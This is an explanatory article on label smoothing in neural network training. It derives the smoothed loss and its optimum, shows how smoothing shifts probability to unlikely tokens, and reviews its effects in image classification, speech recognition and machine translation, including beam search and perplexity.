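# Label smoothing in neural networks: how it changes output distributions and why it can raise the probability of incorrect tokens

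## Cross-entropy, softmax and what a one-hot target asks for

Label smoothing is a method of training neural networks that choose among fixed options, such as an image classifier that picks one of a thousand object names or a language model that picks the next word. Training normally gives each example a target with probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, ε, and spreads it over all the classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image recognition, with ε = 0.1. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation soon adopted it, and others have since used it when fine-tuning large language models, which means training an already trained model further on new data.

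Label smoothing takes a line or two of code, but its effects are harder to see. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the labelled class loses goes to classes that the label marks as wrong. This may not matter in an image classifier that reports only its top choice. It does matter in a language model that samples its words at random, because a wrong word with a little extra probability will sometimes appear in the text. We need a few standard tools to work out how much probability moves and to which words.

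### The loss on a single example

For each of its K classes, a network outputs a raw score called a logit, zₖ, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a language model, the classes are the tokens of its vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and their number is usually written V. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with V = 4. The context is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The ratio of token j's probability to token k's is exp(zⱼ − zₖ), so adding 5 to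 all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the next word in the training text is "all". The target t is then (1, 0, 0, 0), known as a hard or one-hot target. Cross-entropy measures how badly the prediction p fits it:

H(t, p) = −Σₖ tₖ ln pₖ

The zeros in t remove every term except the one for the correct word, so the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82. The loss would be the same if the remaining 0.56 of the probability were all on "the" or spread evenly over the three wrong words.

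Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, that is, by many small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the gradient in two moves. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy gives ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ tₖzₖ, and differentiating with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

which is the predicted probability minus the target. The formula holds for any target that sums to one, including a smoothed one. For the toy example the four values are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A descent step therefore raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three, each in proportion to the probability it currently has. If the logits were free parameters, one step of size 1 would bring them to 1.76, 0.57, −0.05 and −0.58. The probability of "all" would rise to 0.64 and the loss would fall to 0.45.

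With a hard target, this process has no natural end. The gradient on the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the softmax probability of the correct token. Since p stays below 1 while the logits are finite, the gradient stays negative, and widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss. For example, if there are four tokens and the correct logit is d above three equal wrong ones, the loss is ln(1 + 3e⁻ᵈ), which is 1.39 at d = 0, 0.02 at d = 5 and 0.00014 at d = 10. The same gap leaves a higher loss when the vocabulary is larger. With 50,000 tokens, a gap of 10 leaves a loss of 1.18 and gives the correct token a probability of only 0.31.

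Szegedy and colleagues also note that the optimum is unreachable, and add that each component of the gradient lies between −1 and 1. In practice training ends, so the logits stay finite. On an example the network already fits, their final values depend on how long training runs and on any other constraints, because no finite logits minimize the loss.

### One label and the true distribution

Words other than "all" can also follow "So long and thanks for". Each candidate follows this context with some true frequency qₖ. Suppose q is (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05). Each occurrence of the context gives one hard target, and over many occurrences these targets average to q. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss is H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ and the average gradient on logit k is pₖ − qₖ. This average gradient is zero when p equals q, which happens at finite logits if every qₖ is above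 zero.

To see that this point is the minimum, split the average loss in two:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term, the entropy H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ, depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q. It is never negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for all u > 0, so −KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) ≤ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) = 0. Equality holds only when p = q.

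In the example, the entropy is 1.063. The toy model's prediction has an average loss of 1.124, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.061. A far more confident prediction, with 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the others, has an average loss of 1.860. Its loss is lower when "all" comes next but much higher the other 40% of the time. Given enough labels for the same input, plain cross-entropy is lowest at the true distribution, so hard targets do not in themselves make overconfidence optimal.

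But training data seldom contain many labels for the same input. A photograph usually comes with one. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on count-based language models notes that even the entire web is too small for reliable counts of whole sentences, since people keep writing new ones. A long context may well occur only once, with one continuation. For a network large enough to memorise that pair, the loss on it is again lowest at an infinite gap. Shared weights are mainly what keep p near q, because an extreme prediction for one context raises the loss on similar ones. Theory does not settle how well this works in a given network, so studies of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measure it.

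### Probabilities of whole sequences

A translation or an answer consists of many tokens, and a sequence model scores it one token at a time. For an input x and an output w₁ … wₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = Πᵢ p(wᵢ | x, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where each factor comes from a softmax over the vocabulary. During training the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, whatever it would have predicted itself, and the loss is the average of −ln p for the token that actually comes next. Each position is thus a V-way classification with a hard target, and the gradient derived above applies to it unchanged.

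The model must also assign a probability to stopping. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built an early neural system for translating English into French and required every sentence to end with a special end-of-sentence token, EOS. This token lets the model define a single distribution over sequences of all lengths. Without it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length would sum to one, so each length would have its own distribution.

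Their worked example uses a corpus of restaurant queries and a model that conditions each word only on the previous one. The probability of "I want English food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The last factor is the probability of EOS after "food". Without it, the product is about 0.000045, which is the probability that a query begins with those four words.

Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a factor of at most 1, so long outputs tend to have low probability even when every token is likely. If an output has twenty tokens and an EOS, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 0.11. An empty output has only one factor, the probability of EOS.

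For comparisons between texts of different lengths, researchers therefore use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | x, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

For the restaurant query, which has five factors including EOS, the perplexity is about 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely tokens at every step. A model that always gave each token probability 1/V would have a perplexity of V. Lower is better, but perplexities are only safe to compare between models that split text into tokens the same way. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. Two models can rank all candidates identically at every position and still differ widely in perplexity.

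### Turning probabilities into text

The network outputs a distribution, and a separate procedure called decoding turns it into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It is deterministic and can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, so its sequence has probability at most 0.24, while the best sequence through B has probability 0.36.

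Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial outputs. In the version that Sutskever and colleagues used, the decoder extends each partial output with every word in the vocabulary, scores the results by total log probability and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam size. With 80,000 French words and a beam size of 12, the decoder scores up to 960,000 extended outputs per step. When it adds EOS to a partial output, that output moves from the beam to the set of finished candidates. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human reference translations from 0 to 100, an ensemble of five networks reached 33.0 with a beam size of 1, 34.5 with 2 and 34.8 with 12, so most of the improvement came from increasing the beam size from 1 to 2.

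A more thorough search does not always improve the output, because it looks for high probability. Short outputs tend to have higher probability because fewer factors are multiplied together. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes a marked bias towards shorter sentences as the beam grows.

Beam search remains useful where the input largely determines the output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, cites good results for translation with Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Beam search does poorly at open-ended writing, and conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Greedy decoding has a related weakness, as it often produces generic and repetitive text.

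Most large language models instead generate text by sampling. They draw each token at random according to its probability, add it to the context and repeat until they draw EOS. This is mathematically the same as drawing a whole sequence from the model's distribution. Sampling can also draw from the tail, the thousands of tokens that are individually very improbable. Jurafsky and Martin note that these tokens together have enough probability to produce odd sentences fairly often. The risk grows with the length of the text. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on unsuitable tokens, a passage of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

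Part of that tail may come from the cross-entropy loss itself, even without label smoothing. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* describes a hypothesis from 2022 that training on cross-entropy leads models to overestimate the probability of unlikely tokens. The penalty −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so giving a rare token a little extra probability avoids a very large loss if that token turns out to be the target.

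There are two common remedies. One is truncation, as in top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The other is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For the four candidate words, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

| T | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
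| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The zeros come from rounding. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows, the output approaches a uniform distribution. Temperature multiplies every gap between logits by 1/T, so it never changes the order of the tokens. If a wrong token ranks above the right one, changing the temperature won't reverse them.

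## 2015 to 2016: the smoothed loss and the distribution it aims for

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in December 2015, in a paper on redesigning Inception, a family of image-recognition networks from Google, to make it more accurate without much more computation. Most of the paper covers the layout of the network's layers. In one short section, they propose changing the training targets, a method they call label-smoothing regularization. Regularization refers to measures that reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples much better than it handles new ones.

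Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens, and Szegedy and colleagues expected two problems from this. A network that learns to give every training label full probability may not generalize. It may also adapt slowly once its gaps are large, because no logit's gradient exceeds 1 in size. If the logits were free parameters and a wrong class led the correct one by 20, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would move each of the two logits by about 1 toward the other, so the correct class would need about ten steps to catch up. From a gap of 9 it would need about five. They offer this second argument as an intuition and do not test it separately. They also concede that less confidence is undesirable if the aim is only to maximize the likelihood of the training labels.

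Szegedy and colleagues tested label smoothing with ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. Top-5 error, the share for which the right class is not among the first five choices, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. They put the gain at about 0.2 percentage points on both measures. This is a small effect, since 0.3 points is about 145 of their 48,238 validation images, and their next change, splitting a large early filter into smaller ones, lowered top-1 error by another 1.2 points. The gain did not always recur in later networks. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained the newer Inception-v4 on ImageNet and got 80.9% accuracy both with and without smoothing.

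### The loss and its two parts

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target t with a mixture of t and the uniform distribution:

t′ₖ = (1 − ε)tₖ + ε/K

Every class receives ε/K, including the labelled one, whose target becomes 1 − ε + ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and each of the other 999 has 0.0001. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the formula more generally, with εuₖ in place of ε/K for any fixed distribution u. They suggested using the overall label frequencies for u but used the uniform distribution in their experiments. Other researchers later tried other distributions.

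Since cross-entropy is linear in the target, the smoothed loss is a sum of two terms:

H(t′, p) = (1 − ε)H(t, p) + εH(u, p)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, scaled down slightly. The second contains the average of −ln pₖ over all K classes and does not depend on the label. For uniform u, H(u, p) equals ln K + KL(u‖p), so it is lowest when the prediction is uniform and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The second term therefore pulls the prediction towards uniform, while the first pulls it towards the label. Szegedy and colleagues mention a related but not equivalent penalty on low-entropy predictions, which they say they had not tried.

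The four-word example from the previous section, in which the label is "all", shows how the two terms balance. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed target is 0.925 for "all" and 0.025 for each of the other words.

| Probability of "all" | Probability of each other word | Cross-entropy | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.503 |
| 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.349 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.374 |
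| 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.691 |

Cross-entropy falls with each row of the table. The smoothed loss is lowest in the second row, where the prediction equals the smoothed target, and rises again as the prediction becomes more confident.

Software libraries define ε differently. The deep-learning library PyTorch follows the original formula. fairseq, a toolkit for translation and other sequence tasks, gives ε/(K − 1) to each wrong class and nothing extra to the labelled one, so the labelled class's target is exactly 1 − ε. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 under the first convention and 0.90 under the second, while each wrong class gets 0.0100 or 0.0111. With the same ε and two classes, the labelled class's targets differ more, at 0.95 and 0.90. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they differ by a negligible 0.000003 or so. In a PyTorch forum thread, *What is the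 formula for cross entropy loss with label smoothing?*, a programmer's ε/(K − 1) code gives a different result from the library's built-in loss. An ε in the second convention equals εK/(K − 1) in the first, so any result for one applies to the other after this conversion.

### The gradient and the finite gap

The gradient on each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target. It is p − (1 − ε + ε/K) for the labelled class, where p is that class's probability, and pₖ − ε/K for each wrong class k. A descent step now lowers the correct logit when p is above 1 − ε + ε/K, and it raises the logit of any wrong class whose probability is below ε/K.

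Consider an input that always carries the same label. All gradients are zero when the prediction equals the target. The gap between the correct logit and each wrong one is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at this point it is

ln((1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)) = ln(1 + (1 − ε)K/ε)

The gap depends on the number of classes and on ε:

| ε | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 32,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
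| 0.01 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 11.8 |

The documentation of Optax, another software library, describes smoothed labels as favouring small logit gaps. The gaps are small compared with those under hard targets, where the best gap is infinite, but a gap of 12.6 still makes the correct token 288,001 times as likely as any particular wrong one. Even so, the correct token has only 0.9 of the probability, because 31,999 wrong tokens share the rest. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 widens the gap by only about 2.4, whatever the number of classes.

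At this optimum, all the wrong classes have the same logit. For a photograph of a toy poodle, the target gives "miniature poodle" the same probability as "cleaver". Müller and colleagues point out that hard targets let the wrong logits differ widely from one another.

### Which tokens gain probability

If a context has several possible continuations with true frequencies q, its smoothed targets average over many occurrences to

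p* = (1 − ε)q + ε/V

By the same argument as for hard targets, p* is the only distribution that minimizes the average smoothed loss. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) give this formula for translation models in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, and stress that q here is the true distribution over possible next tokens, not the single label in one example. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for classifiers in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*.

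Subtracting q from both sides shows how much each token gains or loses:

p*ₖ − qₖ = ε(1/V − qₖ)

Label smoothing raises a token's probability only if its true probability is below 1/V, the probability under a uniform guess over V tokens, and it takes more from likelier tokens above that threshold. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.00003. A word that follows the context one time in a hundred has a probability 320 times the threshold, so with a smoothing weight of 0.1 it loses nearly a tenth of its probability.

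This example uses ε = 0.1 and three possible continuations, A, B and C. The vocabulary has two other tokens in the first case and 31,997 in the second.

| Token | True probability q | Optimum, V = 5 | Optimum, V = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.630003 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.180003 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.090003 |
| Each other token | 0 | 0.02 | 0.000003 |
| All other tokens together | 0 | 0.04 | 0.099991 |

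With a vocabulary of five tokens, the threshold is 0.2, so A loses probability, B is unchanged, and C and the two impossible tokens gain. With 32,000 tokens, A, B and C each lose about 10% of their probability, and almost all of that goes to tokens that never follow this context.

Smoothing lowers B's average target probability, even though it raises B's target from zero to ε/V in each example labeled A. B is the label in a fifth of the examples, and there smoothing lowers its target probability by nearly 0.1, which outweighs the gain. In a large vocabulary, then, the incorrect tokens that gain probability are the ones that are wrong in nearly every example of the context, while reasonable alternatives to the label lose probability along with it.

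The same threshold applies during training, before the model reaches an optimum. Xia and colleagues subtract the plain cross-entropy gradient from the smoothed one and get ε(qₖ − 1/K) for class k. A descent step on the smoothed loss therefore leaves the logit lower than plain cross-entropy would if the class's true probability is above 1/K, and higher if it is below. The size of this difference depends on the true probability, not on the model's current prediction.

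For any ε below 1, p* ranks the tokens in the same order as q. In a large vocabulary, smoothing moves about the same fraction of each likely token's probability to the tail, so the ratios between likely tokens stay almost unchanged. A is still 3.5 times as likely as B after smoothing. Raising the temperature, by contrast, brings the probabilities of A and B closer together but leaves a token with zero probability at zero.

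At the optimum, every token has a probability between ε/V and 1 − ε + ε/V. With ε = 0.1, the upper limit is about 0.9, even where only one continuation is possible. The lower limit also applies to EOS at the first position, where stopping would produce an empty output. If smoothing uses a distribution u other than the uniform one, the lower limit for token k becomes εuₖ, and smoothing raises the token's probability only if qₖ is below uₖ.

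### Training on randomly replaced labels

Szegedy and colleagues also interpreted the smoothed target t′ as the distribution of a noisy label, produced by replacing the true label, with probability ε, with a class drawn uniformly at random from all K. Training on these noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy gives the same average loss and gradient as label smoothing, and therefore the same optimum, (1 − ε)q + ε/K.

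*DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) redraws each label in the current batch with probability ε at every training step, picking at random from all the classes. The draw sometimes picks the original class, so with ten classes and ε = 0.1 about 9% of the labels end up wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered the error of a small network from 0.86% to 0.66%. The benefit was larger with only 600 training images, where the error fell from 10.92% to 6.38%.

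Xie and colleagues also trained the same network with the equivalent soft targets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Soft targets gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, while randomly replaced labels clearly improved it. The two methods have the same average gradient, but randomly replacing labels adds variation around it, and this variation apparently regularized the network. The comparison covers one small network on two easy datasets, so it does not rule out a benefit from soft targets elsewhere. It shows that two methods with the same optimum can produce networks of different accuracy.

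Unlike the label errors that DisturbLabel introduces, an annotator's mistake stays the same each time the network sees the image, so a large network can memorize it. In theory, label smoothing should only make such data worse. If a share ρ of the labels is drawn uniformly at random, the observed labels have the distribution (1 − ρ)q + ρ/K, and smoothing then lowers the weight on q to (1 − ε)(1 − ρ). With 20% noise and ε = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.72.

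In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and found that label smoothing improved accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With ε = 0.1, the accuracy of a 32-layer network rose from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 70.9% to 71.1%, and the best result there was 71.6% at ε = 0.2.

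The improvement came from smoothing making the network less likely to memorize wrong labels. On the CIFAR-100 training images with replaced labels, the network trained without smoothing predicted the true class 39.9% of the time and the false label 17.9% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to the second term of the loss, which does not depend on the label. In a linear classifier, that term is lowest when all weights are zero, so it shrinks the weights much as an explicit penalty on their size would. They leave open how far this explanation extends to deep networks.

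In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that the advantage of smoothing disappears at high noise rates, where a negative ε can do better. With three classes and ε = −0.3, the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which sharpens the label instead of softening it. The arithmetic above suggests why this can help. The weight on q matches what a smoothing of ε₀ would give it on clean labels when (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) = 1 − ε₀, so ε is negative whenever ρ exceeds ε₀. Wei and colleagues prove the two-class version of this rule. If the best value on clean data is 0.1 and 20% of the labels are random, the rule gives ε = −0.125. Yet Lukasik and colleagues saw gains from positive smoothing at that noise rate. The rule describes the distribution that minimizes the expected loss and leaves out memorization, which is the main danger when each image has only one label.

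### Comparison with smoothed counts

Mixing observed frequencies with a uniform distribution is much older than neural networks. Language models based on counting would give probability zero to any word that had not yet followed a context, so their builders added a small number a to every count. This is additive smoothing. If token k follows a context nₖ times out of N, its estimated probability is

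(nₖ + a) / (N + aV) = (1 − ε)nₖ/N + ε/V, where ε = aV/(N + aV)

The right-hand side has the same form as the optimum under label smoothing, with the observed frequency in place of q. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, and A, B and C follow a context 7, 2 and 1 times. Adding 0.222 to every count and dividing by the new total gives 0.65, 0.20, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.02, the same values as in the table above.

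In additive smoothing, the uniform part compensates for limited data, and its weight shrinks as data accumulate. If *a* stays at 0.222 and the number of observations rises from 10 to 1,000, ε falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, and the estimate approaches the true frequencies. Label smoothing instead uses the same ε for a context that occurs once and for one that occurs a million times. To keep ε at 0.1, additive smoothing would have to add 22.2 to every count after 1,000 observations and 22,222 after a million. The optimum under label smoothing therefore remains different from the true distribution however much data there is.

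### Why trained networks only approximate the optimum

These results assume a model that can produce any distribution for any input and has reached the minimum of the average loss. Real networks do not reach that minimum. Liang and colleagues examined translation models trained with ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and found some tokens with probabilities below the floor, which would be impossible at the optimum. They attribute this to limited expressiveness and imperfect optimization. A network computes all its logits from one internal vector, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot set all 32,000 logits independently.

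The loss also only weakly penalizes a single token for departing from its floor probability of ε/V. If a token that never follows the context has a tenth of that probability, with the difference spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the average loss rises by only about 0.000004. If all the impossible tokens together have probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.02. A trained model will therefore probably get the total probability of the tail roughly right, while individual tokens lie well above or below ε/V.

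Limited data can also keep a network's output from matching (1 − ε)q + ε/V. For a context that occurs only once in training, the loss is lowest at the smoothed one-hot target, which gives about 0.9 to the token that happened to follow and ε/V to every other token, including good alternatives. As with hard targets, the network gets closer to the intended distribution only by learning from similar contexts. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers. The formula describes a model's output where the model fits the data well, and no model fits equally well everywhere. A smoothed network can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

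## 2016 to 2018: adoption in speech recognition and machine translation

Speech recognizers and translation systems pass a whole distribution over possible next tokens to beam search at every step. If the top token has probability 0.999, choosing it lowers a hypothesis's log probability by 0.001, while choosing any other token lowers it by at least 6.9. Hypotheses that choose another token then almost never win, even when the top token is wrong. Speech researchers adopted label smoothing to make these distributions less extreme.

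### Speech recognition

In *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) trained a network to turn recordings directly into characters, using the Wall Street Journal dataset of newspaper text read aloud. At each step, the network outputs a distribution over 31 tokens: the letters, a space, an apostrophe, a noise marker, and start and end tokens.

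They blamed hard targets for two problems. First, hard targets train the network to produce very peaked distributions, which cannot indicate sensible alternatives, such as words that sound the same. Second, once the network predicts a character well, the gradient p − t is close to zero, so little training signal reaches the layers that process the audio. Smoothing only partly solves the second problem, because the gradient still vanishes once the prediction matches the smoothed target.

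To see how much peaked distributions hurt the search, they took a network trained on hard targets and varied only the softmax temperature, between 0.5 and 4. Greedy decoding had the same error rate at every temperature, since temperature does not change how the tokens rank by probability. With beam search, high temperatures produced transcripts with missing text, often because they ended too early.

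For example, suppose the right token has probability 0.99 at every step and the other 30 tokens share the rest equally. A correct transcript of 60 tokens then has probability 0.55, and an empty one has 0.0003. Flattening the distribution with T = 2 lowers the right token's probability to 0.645 and raises each of the others to 0.012. The correct transcript's probability is the product of 60 lowered factors, so it falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹². The empty transcript's probability has only one factor, which rises to 0.012, so the empty transcript is now far more likely than the correct one.

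Chorowski and Jaitly therefore allowed EOS only when its probability was close to that of the most probable token. With this rule, beam search made fewer errors as the temperature rose.

They then trained networks on two kinds of smoothed target. Unigram smoothing gave the labelled character 0.95 and shared the other 0.05 among all characters in proportion to their frequency. Neighbourhood smoothing, their own proposal, gave the labelled character 0.9 and shared the other 0.1 among the two characters before it and the two after it in the transcript. For the "a" in "chase", "h" and "s" get about 0.036 each, and "c" and "e" about 0.014 each. They expected this to make the network more likely to err by skipping a character, a mistake the search could recover from.

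The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Each figure is an average of two runs. The language model is a separate model of English text that predicts each word from the two before it.

| Training targets | Validation | Test | Validation, with language model | Test, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 17.9 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
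| Unigram smoothing | 13.7 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 14.1 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

Without a language model, unigram smoothing removed a quarter of the test errors, a much larger gain than the 0.3 points on ImageNet. The result nearly matched the 10.5% error rate of a far deeper network. Chorowski and Jaitly report no result for uniform smoothing, the version that most later systems use.

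Most of the gain came from better prediction of the next character, not from giving beam search more alternatives. Neighbourhood smoothing lowered the error rate on the validation recordings by nearly 3 percentage points with greedy decoding, compared with 3.8 points with a beam of 10. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, still recommends smoothing as a remedy for overconfidence, but it wrongly lists those 3 points as a reduction in character errors.

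Chorowski and Jaitly also remark that the smoothed network no longer needed the rule on EOS, which they attribute to using the same temperature, T = 1, in training and decoding. The kind of smoothing probably mattered too, because neighbourhood smoothing raises the target for EOS only at the last two characters of a transcript. Uniform smoothing raises it at every position before EOS, and later researchers connected this with empty outputs.

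The remark applies only to decoding without a language model. When a language model was added, wide beam searches often produced transcripts that skipped part of the recording. In one example, the network gave the correct transcript a log probability of −34.5 and the empty transcript −12.5, and the language model's scores favored the empty one by an even wider margin. Restricting EOS was not enough at large beam sizes, even for a network trained with label smoothing. A bonus for coverage, the number of audio frames the network had attended to, worked better. Rewarding length directly also helped, but it added more unwanted words.

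*State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes a recognizer trained with uniform label smoothing to prevent overconfident predictions. *Improved training for online end-to-end speech recognition systems* (2017) extends the idea to models that output a label or a blank for each short stretch of audio, though it uses the formula for the confidence penalty, a closely related method.

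### Better translations with worse likelihood

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the network design that most large language models build on. They trained it to translate, with ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and compared three values of ε on English-to-German validation data. They decoded with a beam size of 4 and a length penalty, which offsets the advantage of short outputs. The last column of the table is a theoretical limit.

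| ε | Perplexity | BLEU | 4.67 / (1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 25.3 | 4.67 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 | 5.19 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 | 5.84 |

Perplexity worsened with each increase in ε, while BLEU rose by about half a point. Vaswani and colleagues say only that the model "learns to be more unsure".

At the optimum, smoothing has to worsen perplexity, because the smoothed loss aims for p* = (1 − ε)q + ε/V instead of the true distribution q. This raises the average of −ln p by KL(q‖p*), which is positive unless q is uniform. The increase also has a limit. Since p*ₖ is at least (1 − ε)qₖ for every token, ln(qₖ/p*ₖ) is at most −ln(1 − ε), and so is its average:

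KL(q‖p*) ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

Perplexity therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), or 1.11 for ε = 0.1. With a large vocabulary, the factor is usually close to this limit because each likely token keeps about 1 − ε of its probability.

If the unsmoothed Transformer had matched q exactly, smoothing would have raised its perplexity to about the values in the last column. The measured increases were about half and two thirds of the increases those values imply. Smoothing may have reduced overfitting, which would have offset part of the increase, or the network may not have fully learned the smoothed targets. These figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

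BLEU can improve at the same time because it depends only on the translation that the search returns. A network that minimized its training loss exactly would rank the tokens in the same order with or without smoothing, so greedy decoding would return the same translation. The gain must therefore come from how a real network learns or from how beam search responds to the new probabilities. Müller and colleagues tested whether flatter outputs are enough by raising the temperature of a Transformer trained on hard targets. Its BLEU score improved slightly but stayed below the smoothed network's, although its likelihood was better at every temperature they tried. Flattening explained only part of the gain, as in the speech experiment.

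Half a BLEU point is a small difference, and Vaswani and colleagues do not report repeated runs. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) gives firmer evidence from German-to-English translation. Over five runs with different random seeds, smoothing raised the average BLEU score from 31.78 to 32.23, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.10. *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018) reports a gain of 0.32 on a German-to-English task from the same series.

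Edunov and colleagues also found that label smoothing helped a later stage of training, in which the model generates several translations and learns to prefer those with higher BLEU. This stage added 0.64 BLEU points to a model trained with label smoothing and 0.33 to one trained without it. They believe less sharp distributions make a better starting point.

Smoothing soon became a standard setting. *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization* notes that the Transformer's public code already included it, and the training command in fairseq's *Evaluating Pre-trained Models* sets ε to 0.1, so researchers could study a smoothed model without choosing smoothing themselves.

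### Wider beams, worse translations

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size for eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality fell once the beam grew beyond an optimal size, which ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each score by the output's length raised the best quality for five of the eight pairs and moved most of the optimal sizes to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell at larger sizes. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, also found that very large beams produced worse translations.

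Label smoothing probably did not cause the results Koehn and Knowles reported, because they used systems that the University of Edinburgh had built in 2016, before smoothing was common in translation. Multiplying probabilities already favors short outputs, so any effect of smoothing on length is additional.

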